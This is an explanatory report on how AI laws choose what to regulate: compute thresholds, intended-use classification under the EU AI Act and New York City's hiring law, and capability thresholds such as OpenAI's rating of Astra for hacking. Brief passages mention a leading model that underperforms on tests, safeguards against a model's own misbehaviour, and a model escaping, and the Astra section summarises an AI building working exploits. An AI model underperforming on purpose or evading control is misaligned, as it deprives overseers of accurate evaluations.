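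Three US states have enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The first, California's, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that New York replaced its own wording with California's in March 2026 and that the Illinois law matches it.

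| Law | Compute line | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The strictest duties apply above $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Follows California's wording |

The number 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market at the time had used that much compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, sees no strong technical basis for the figure.

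In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations. They came from 12 developers, and the first was GPT-4. That count is now 18 months old and must be far too low. The first model above 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that the leading models now use roughly 10^27 operations. That is ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one.

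### Two federal drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill starts from a training-compute threshold of 10^26 and then uses financial tests to define three tiers. The tests cover the previous three years and count a company together with its affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the one below it.

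| Tier | Trigger | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Have a licensed outside body assess its risk controls continuously |

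The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places a company in a higher tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It might still use the model for its own research, and the model could do great harm if it escaped or was stolen. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) avoids this gap by covering a developer above the compute line if it has either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

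Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, and the draft leaked in October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its compute threshold is 10^25, a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, and that the count again includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after criticism from AI safety advocates, the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The advocates mainly objected to weak checks on evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a dangerous model.

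David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the compute line. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later argued, on 30 November, that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Sacks is right that start-ups can reach this line. A well-funded one can afford fourteen million dollars, and the price will fall as chips improve. How much this would hurt a start-up depends on the rules it would face. The rules in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* apply only to companies that also meet the revenue or spending test, so nearly all start-ups would be exempt. The leaked draft also has a $500 million revenue test, but it defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model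 above 10^25 operations, or started to. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against the draft than against the policy Anthropic had published in June.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers must reserve chips and plan their data months in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts. They also know a model's intended use early, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Rijo adds that compute is "easy to count and hard to fake".

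When a training run above the threshold cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, the rule also excluded almost every university, hobbyist and ordinary software company without having to define any of them.

Training compute was also once closely correlated with capability. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in training compute, provided the developer chose the model's size well. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude. It did not show when particular abilities would appear, and a small improvement in predicting text could come with a large improvement in programming. But a model trained with a hundred times more compute was reliably better at nearly everything.

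### The weakening link with capability

Kaplan's result compares models built with similar methods, and the methods keep improving. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. The 10^26 line dates from October 2023, so by January 2026, when California's law took effect, a run of 10^25 could have matched what a run of 10^26 would have achieved in October 2023. The estimate is rough, with a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from about a year and a half to nearly four years. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) predicts that these gains will speed up and argues that they could leave fixed lines with little connection to regulators' aims.

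Prices have fallen faster still. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that average, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These are the costs of running a model, not training one, and they also reflect cheaper chips and better software, so a regulator could not simply divide its training-compute threshold by 13 every year. But they show how soon an ability that only the most expensive models had can become widely available.

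Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student may be trained to reproduce the teacher's written answers or the probabilities it assigns to each possible token. Either method avoids much of the work of finding good answers from scratch. In January 2025 DeepSeek took several small open-weight models and trained them further on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 reasoning model. The version with 32 billion weights beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and science tests. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had been trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and the extra training added very little to that total. Small models tend to retain fewer facts than their teachers, but that may not reassure a regulator worried about step-by-step skill in chemistry or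 hacking.

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work for longer on each answer. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. The 140-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 500-token answer, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. With that reasoning, it may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. Existing compute regimes don't count this computation, so the model is in the same tier either way. Even the longer answer takes far less computation than the training run, so a user with modest funds can afford it.

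All this makes a compute threshold worse at detecting dangerous models below it, but is a much weaker reason to exempt the models above it. A company that uses 10^27 operations to train a model today also has the better algorithms, so its model is more capable than the old relationship between compute and capability would suggest.

### Ways to stay below a line

The simplest way to stay below a compute threshold is to stop training slightly early. If the developer in the first example trains on 11.4 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion, total compute falls to 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. By Kaplan's relationship, this 5% cut in compute raises the prediction error by about 0.3%, which no user would notice.

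The leading developers would have to sacrifice more to avoid the trigger. A company whose model would use 10^27 operations would have to cut its training compute by 90% to get below the American threshold and by 99% to get below the European one. By Epoch's estimates, the 99% cut is larger than the difference in training compute between GPT-4 and GPT-3. Heim and Koessler's argument that evading a compute trigger weakens the model is therefore strong for companies far above a threshold but weak for those just above it.

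A developer could also divide the work among several models. Suppose it trains five specialist models, for programming, biology, law, mathematics and general conversation, using 8 × 10^24 operations for each. A small program sends each question to the right model. Customers see a single product, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, but each model in it is below the EU's threshold. Each model would know less outside its own field, though a regulator worried about biology would care mainly about the biology model.

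The American definitions make it harder, in principle, to hide a model's training compute by dividing the training between companies. Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run as well as later changes. If one company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a model and another adds 5 × 10^25, the second company's model totals 1.3 × 10^26. But the second company may not know the first figure, particularly if it downloaded the weights from a developer that published no details. The FRONTIER Act's rule that counts affiliates together does not help, because it applies to revenue and spending.

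Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, causes the largest disagreement over what to count. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights has trained on 20 trillion tokens. It generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, which takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. A student model with 20 billion weights then trains on those answers and on four trillion tokens of other text.

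| What the regulator counts | Student's total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^23 | Below both lines |
| That, plus writing the synthetic data | 2.6 × 10^24 | Below both lines |
| That, plus training the teacher | About 1.2 × 10^26 | Above both lines |

A recital of the AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward the total, which suggests the second row applies. California's definition mentions only the original training run and later modifications. The third row would cover the student, but also any model that learned from a few thousand of the teacher's answers, including a harmless one that sorts customer complaints. New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause that explicitly covered distilled models, which was the most direct way to address this kind of avoidance, but the legislature removed it when it adopted California's wording.

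Fine-tuning raises a similar question about who is responsible. Read literally, the American definitions could make someone a frontier developer for spending $500 to adapt a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the original training counts toward the total. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for the AI Act treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original compute. That protects small users, but a cheap modification can also remove a model's safeguards, and it would normally use too little compute to reach that threshold.

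### Chips built to fit the export rules

In one documented case, a company designed a product around a numerical limit in American controls on chip exports. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials calculated the processing score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing.

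Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it offered them the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a similar processing speed but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900.

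| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (GB/s) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The limit on data exchange was meant to slow large training runs, which spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers found ways to reduce the delay. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on 2,048 H800s using software it had written to keep the chips calculating during data transfers.

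In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange limit. Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data. The department also added a test of processing score per square millimetre, so that manufacturers could not get around the rule by selling more, smaller chips. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a new, lower limit of 2,400. This time Nvidia had to cut processing speed by about 85% from the H100's to comply. The H20 was poor for training, but its large, fast memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government required licences for it as well.

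Both redesigns followed the rules to the letter, but the first hurt Nvidia's customers far less than the second, because good software could partly make up for slower links. Training compute used to be hard to replace, like processing speed, but it now looks more like link speed because developers can partly make up for it with distillation and longer reasoning. The government also took a year to rewrite the first rule, even though it knew about the A800 almost immediately and could change the limits without a vote in Congress.

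### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses and give the trigger a smaller role. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's working group on frontier models that compute is an excellent initial filter. It recommended combining compute with exemptions, tiered duties and more than one definition, and considered capability evaluations an especially promising complement. On this view, someone must examine any model that crosses the threshold, and the result decides what happens next.

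This works well for harmless models that cross the line, because their developers pay for some tests and a notification and can then leave the stricter tier. It does nothing about a dangerous model below the line, because nobody examines it. Missing a dangerous model is much worse than including a harmless one, so a filter should err towards including too many models. That favours a line at 10^25 over one at 10^26, as long as the first duties are light. Light duties would also answer much of Sacks's complaint, since a start-up can afford a notification more easily than a full audit.

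A compute threshold low enough to include the student model in the example above, which used 6 × 10^23 operations, would also include a great many ordinary models. A separate trigger for models distilled from a covered model would be more precise. A developer knows which model generated its training data, though an inspector may have trouble proving it if the developer bought the data through a third party.

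### Should the line move?

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to drop fixed thresholds. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, develop a definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. It worries mainly that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon apply to hundreds, whose developers would pay for audits and reports that bring no benefit. It also recognises that a fixed threshold could miss an efficient but dangerous model.

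The growing number of models above 10^26 is weaker evidence of overreach than the Center suggests. If 200 models could each help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that covered all 200 would be working as intended. A model does not become safer because more capable ones have been released. The part of the AI Act that the Center praises has a related problem, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a model could fall outside the definition and still have a dangerous skill.

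An early version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this problem. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that this version also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if their developers expected them to perform as well as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance standard would therefore stay the same even if the compute needed to meet it fell. The drawback is that developers have to predict performance before training, and those that prefer a low prediction can usually find a way to justify one.

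Compute thresholds can also change, but laws and bills differ on who may change them and in which direction. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Another federal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them.

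As chips get cheaper, more companies cross any given compute threshold, and some of their models may pose little risk, which is a reason to raise the threshold. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The bill tells officials to take algorithmic efficiency into account but does not let them lower the threshold, which is the change that efficiency gains usually call for. If the department could publish a new threshold each year, higher or lower, developers could still check whether a training run would cross it before they start.

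## Intended use as a trigger

A compute threshold assigns a model to a tier by how much computation was used to train it. For most of its strict rules, the EU's AI Act relies instead on the intended use declared by the system's provider. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Intended use is a better guide than any technical feature to how badly a system could hurt someone. But the provider writes the description that determines its system's tier, and experience in New York City suggests that outsiders may be unable to tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the rules.

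### How the AI Act classifies a system

A provider works through four steps:

1. It checks whether the Act bans the practice altogether. The bans cover social scoring, for example, and inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
2. It checks whether the system is a safety component of a product under EU safety law, such as a lift or a toy, or is itself such a product. If so, and if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, the system is high-risk.
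3. It looks for the system's purpose in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system with a listed use is normally high-risk.
4. If the use is on the list, the provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for systems that play only a minor part in a decision.

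The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain these steps with practical examples. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Like the Commission's machinery guide, the final guidelines will not be binding.

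In the draft, the Commission interprets the second step broadly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) explains that the test is whether a product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny". Many companies had assumed that the step covered only products that an outside body must assess, but it also covers products that makers may assess themselves only if they follow official standards. Part B of the machinery list sets that condition, so a locked camera that guards a metal press could be high-risk under the AI Act even if it is not "self-evolving". The dispute over that phrase would then mainly affect who assesses the product.

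The exemption in the fourth step applies to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. If a system meets one of these conditions, its provider does not also have to show that it is safe. Under the draft, nobody assesses the risk separately, and some risk may remain. However, the exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, reliability or performance at work.

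### One hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and scores each applicant out of 100, using patterns it found in records of past hires. The program inferred its scoring from data, so it counts as AI, unlike a fixed table of points written by a manager.

The program falls under Annex III, which covers systems for recruiting people and specifically lists filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. It is not a safety component, and it does not carry out a banned practice, though it probably would if the company added a feature that judged from video whether an applicant seemed nervous.

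The European Commission does not accept that a system only prepares for a human decision if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case, so the company could not use that argument for a score given to a recruiter. The program also profiles applicants, since it uses their personal data to predict how well they will do a job, and that alone rules out the exemption. The program is therefore high-risk. The company must carry out a conformity assessment but can do it itself, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor.

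Small changes in what hiring software does can change the result, as these examples from the draft show:

| What the software does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Targets job advertisements at social media users by age, education or profession | High-risk |
| Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
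| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt |
| Looks for unusual decisions in current hiring and evaluates the recruiters | High-risk, because it profiles the recruiters |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's CV, for the candidate only | Not on the list |

The systems in the first and last rows could use the same model, and no technical feature separates them. Comparing a CV with a job description is high-risk when an employer does it to rank applicants, but not when an applicant does it to improve the CV.

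A program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has chosen the qualifications, but the Commission considers it high-risk if it chooses them itself, because a badly chosen requirement can exclude people before they apply. Osborne Clarke expects the exemption to help few companies in recruitment or credit assessment, because their systems usually involve some profiling.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

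The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because of a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

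The postponement also gives providers more time to put old designs on the market. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that type and model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that launched the CV program in November 2027 could sell the same version for years. This rewards providers for leaving old designs unchanged, a problem that also affects medical software. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on 2 August 2030.

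A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed to abolish this registration. The final Omnibus kept it but removed two items from the form: the summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of countries where it is available. This saves providers little work, since they must still write the full assessment, and the loss to the public is greater. A rejected applicant can look up which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but not the argument for it. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

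The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider has set its purpose as preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not qualify. Because providers set the purpose, they have considerable influence over the result, and a table in the European Commission's draft rates their control over this test as "High".

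A separate test limits that control, because a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The draft gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that merely schedules the heating is not a safety component if a fault would leave the house cold. The provider can truthfully describe both as energy-saving features without changing how either is classified.

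Most of Annex III has no equivalent of the failure test. A program whose mistakes may deprive thousands of people of a job is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the list.

### Why use predicts severity

Suppose a program makes a wrong recommendation in 2% of the 100,000 cases it handles each year. Those 2,000 mistakes do little harm if the program recommends films, but if it ranks emergency calls, they give callers the wrong priority, and some may die waiting for an ambulance. The error rate, model and temperature could be the same in both uses. The use determines who a mistake affects, how much they can lose and whether anyone can put it right afterwards.

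Intended use also does well on two of the other tests of a trigger. A company normally knows what a specialised product is for before it starts building, so the duties can begin early. The trigger should also last, because a decision about someone's job or asylum claim will still matter when today's models are obsolete. However, a dangerous new use stays off the Annex III list until the Commission adds it, which it can do after an annual review by a delegated act (a faster procedure than new legislation).

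Intended use cannot predict how likely a mistake is. A carefully tested CV program and a carelessly made one are in the same tier. Schuett made the same point about applications in general. The law needs another way to distinguish products with the same purpose, such as testing them.

Intended use also depends on the provider's view of the product, which can differ from how an organisation later relies on it. An official classifying Horizon by its purpose in 1999 would have called it branch accounting software. It became far more dangerous when the Post Office began using its figures to prosecute people, which the official could not have foreseen from Fujitsu's manuals. A list of intended uses works best when organisations buy the product to make serious decisions, as with hiring and credit software.

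The list can treat the same analysis differently depending on who orders it. According to the Commission's draft, if an accounting firm uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to, the system is not high-risk under the law-enforcement category. If the police delegate that work to the firm, the firm acts on their behalf and the law-enforcement list can apply. One reason for the distinction is that police, unlike accountants, can arrest people. But an accounting firm's report may also lead to an arrest, and the person arrested may never learn that software prompted it.

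### Models with no single use

Intended use works poorly as a trigger for a general-purpose model, because the developer does not know at release whether customers will use the model to write adverts, review asylum applications or control a warehouse. One new prompt can create a new use, as with the lung-cancer tool in the section on open-ended input.

Intended purpose also doesn't help against deliberate misuse. No company declares that its model is for building biological weapons, and the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they manage risks, but it does not normally make a system high-risk.

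The Act therefore has separate duties for general-purpose models, which apply however customers use them. Since August 2025, developers have had to document how they made a model, give technical information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models above its compute threshold pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

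These duties address misuse and also help the makers of high-risk products. A small company that builds its CV program on another firm's model needs to know that model's limits before it can assess its own product. But the developer of a model below the systemic-risk tier mainly has documentation duties, and does not have to test whether the model helps with hacking. A capable distilled model may well fall below that tier.

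A general-purpose system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, can still be high-risk under the ordinary rules. The European Commission's draft bases the system's intended purpose on everything the provider publishes about it, including its instructions, sales materials and terms of service. If these present the system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system's capabilities can therefore affect its classification indirectly.

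Read strictly, this would make many chatbots high-risk by default. The obvious response for providers is to exclude hiring, credit and the other listed uses in the same words in all their documents. That would make the documents more consistent and might reduce the number of customers who rank applicants with a chatbot, but it wouldn't change the software.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates hiring software by its use. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool.

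The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 24 / 30, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

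The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

An employer can stay outside this definition and still let software determine who gets a job. Suppose it gives equal weight to a tool's score and a recruiter's rating, both out of ten. The tool does not have more weight than the recruiter, so the law does not apply. But recruiters often give nearly everyone a similar rating, while the tool uses the whole scale:

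| | Tool | Recruiter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Applicant B | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The recruiter prefers B, but A gets the job. If every recruiter's rating lies between 6 and 8, the tool's scores determine the outcome whenever they differ by more than two points. An inspector could discover this from the employer's records, but not from its website or written policy.

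Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance with the law in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 student investigators examine 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not prove mass evasion, although they look like it. An employer with no audit report may not use such software, may use software that falls outside the definition, may have published the report somewhere the students did not find it, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because one cannot tell from a missing notice which explanation is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law. If only 20 did, 18 audit reports would mean that 90% of them had published one, but if 200 did, the figure would be 9%.

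Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that received a worse result could also have reread the definition, decided that its recruiters had the final say, and published nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years, partly because the city's hotline misdirected calls about such tools, including three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

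The auditors' result is better evidence of a problem than the students' because the auditors examined the same companies as the city and found far more potential violations. Still, the review does not establish that any of these were actual violations, or that any company had redesigned its hiring process to escape the law. Its clearest finding is that enforcement that relies on complaints will produce few of them when candidates cannot see whether software played any part in a rejection.

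The EU's registration rule would fix part of this problem. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has to register in a database, so inspectors can find these companies and check some of them, whereas New York employers that consider themselves outside the law file nothing. But an EU provider that decides its product has no Annex III use does not register either, so the authorities will not know which other providers should have claimed the exemption.

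The penalties also differ greatly. New York's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation. A large employer might rationally risk those fines rather than publish evidence that its software disadvantages women. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

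### Disclaimers, nominal reviewers and divided systems

The easiest way to avoid a trigger based on purpose is to disclaim the purpose. A company could sell a "team productivity assistant" whose terms of service forbid its use in hiring, then release a sales video in which it ranks CVs. Under the Commission's draft, the disclaimer would not count, because the provider's overall presentation promotes the use that the terms exclude. This rule works well against a careless company, but a more careful one would leave out the video and let customers discover the feature themselves.

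Under the Act, a deployer that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A recruitment agency that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants, for example, may have to write the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens.

This deters large organisations with lawyers, but it can leave the duties with someone who cannot perform them. The original provider normally has to help, and the Omnibus specifies that this includes supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But the provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear disclaimer can therefore keep the provider out of the high-risk tier and leave the agency to assess a model whose workings it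 cannot examine.

Companies can also add a person who nominally makes the decision. New York's definition encourages this because it excludes a tool if a human judgement carries at least as much weight. Under the AI Act, this almost never works. According to the Commission's draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a use is in Annex III, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier simply by requiring human review. The person's role can matter only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. In one of the draft's examples, a background check labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but the system is still high-risk because applicants with a bad label may already have been ruled out by then.

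A provider might instead divide the software into three modules. One extracts skills from a CV, another compares them with the job, and a third sorts the results. Each could look like a clerical task. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it applies the same principle to agents that work in combination. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion concludes that this effectively stops providers from avoiding high-risk classification this way. That seems right for modules that one company configures to work together. But as with a divided agent, an employer can connect modules from three suppliers, none of which intended the combination, and the employer then has the duties.

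Horion sees self-assessment as a deliberate choice by the EU, not a loophole. He says it avoids the burden of having outsiders classify every system and makes the provider's written reasons a serious legal responsibility. Authorities can re-examine a classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Osborne Clarke adds that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with the provider's classification. This commercial check is stronger when the customer would face duties of its own, though a customer that also benefits from a lower tier has less reason to object.

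Redesigning a service for candidates instead of employers may be harder to counter. Under the draft, software that targets job advertisements at particular social media users is high-risk because it affects who hears about a vacancy. Software that ranks vacancies at a candidate's request, and shows the ranking to nobody else, is not on the high-risk list. A job site could therefore turn some of its advertising into a personal recommendation service. This would benefit candidates by giving them more control, but a biased ranking could still steer women away from better-paid jobs.

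For one kind of harm, the EU no longer relies on intended purpose alone. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, as well as systems whose design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. A company cannot avoid the ban by stating in its terms that users must not create such material.

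A similar rule for hiring would cover any chatbot that readily ranks applicants and has no safeguard against it. It would be much harder to satisfy than the new ban, because the material the ban targets is nearly always recognisable from the request or the result. By contrast, the same request to rank five CVs could come from an employer choosing whom to reject or from a student who invented all five for a class exercise.

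## Measured capability as a trigger

A company's description of its product reveals little about what a general-purpose model could do for a hacker. A capability trigger places a model in a stricter tier if tests show that it can do something sufficiently dangerous. AI companies have such triggers in their own safety policies, and the US government has begun to use one. Measured capability is a better guide to harm than training compute or any technical feature, but high scores are more informative than low ones. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, while one that fails may only have needed more time or better tools. At least one leading model also does not always perform as well as it can.

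### From a harm to a set of safeguards

To set a capability threshold, a company or regulator names a harm and works out which ability would let a model cause it. It then chooses tests of that ability, decides what level is too dangerous, and attaches safeguards to that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI calls its top level "Critical". For hacking, it works like this:

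| Decision | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking |
|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Ability | Attacking well-defended computer systems without human help |
| Tests | Automated benchmarks, then closer study by experts if needed |
| Level | Working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or a complete new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal |
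| Safeguards | Protection against misuse, theft and the model's own misbehaviour, starting during development |

A model rated "High" needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model rated "Critical", the next level up, needs them earlier because it could do serious damage inside the company or after being stolen, even if it is never released.

OpenAI chooses test scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level such as Critical, but no score settles the matter. A group of company leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This prevents a model from being left out of the tier because it scored one point too low on one test. It also leaves outsiders with little to check, since the definition depends on words such as "many" and "hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,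 a critique of the framework, says the Critical level for hacking "sounds extremely high", but a model reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the definition.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

That model was Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on recent internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

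OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence it gathered over the next few weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed only between June and August. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts then tried it on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

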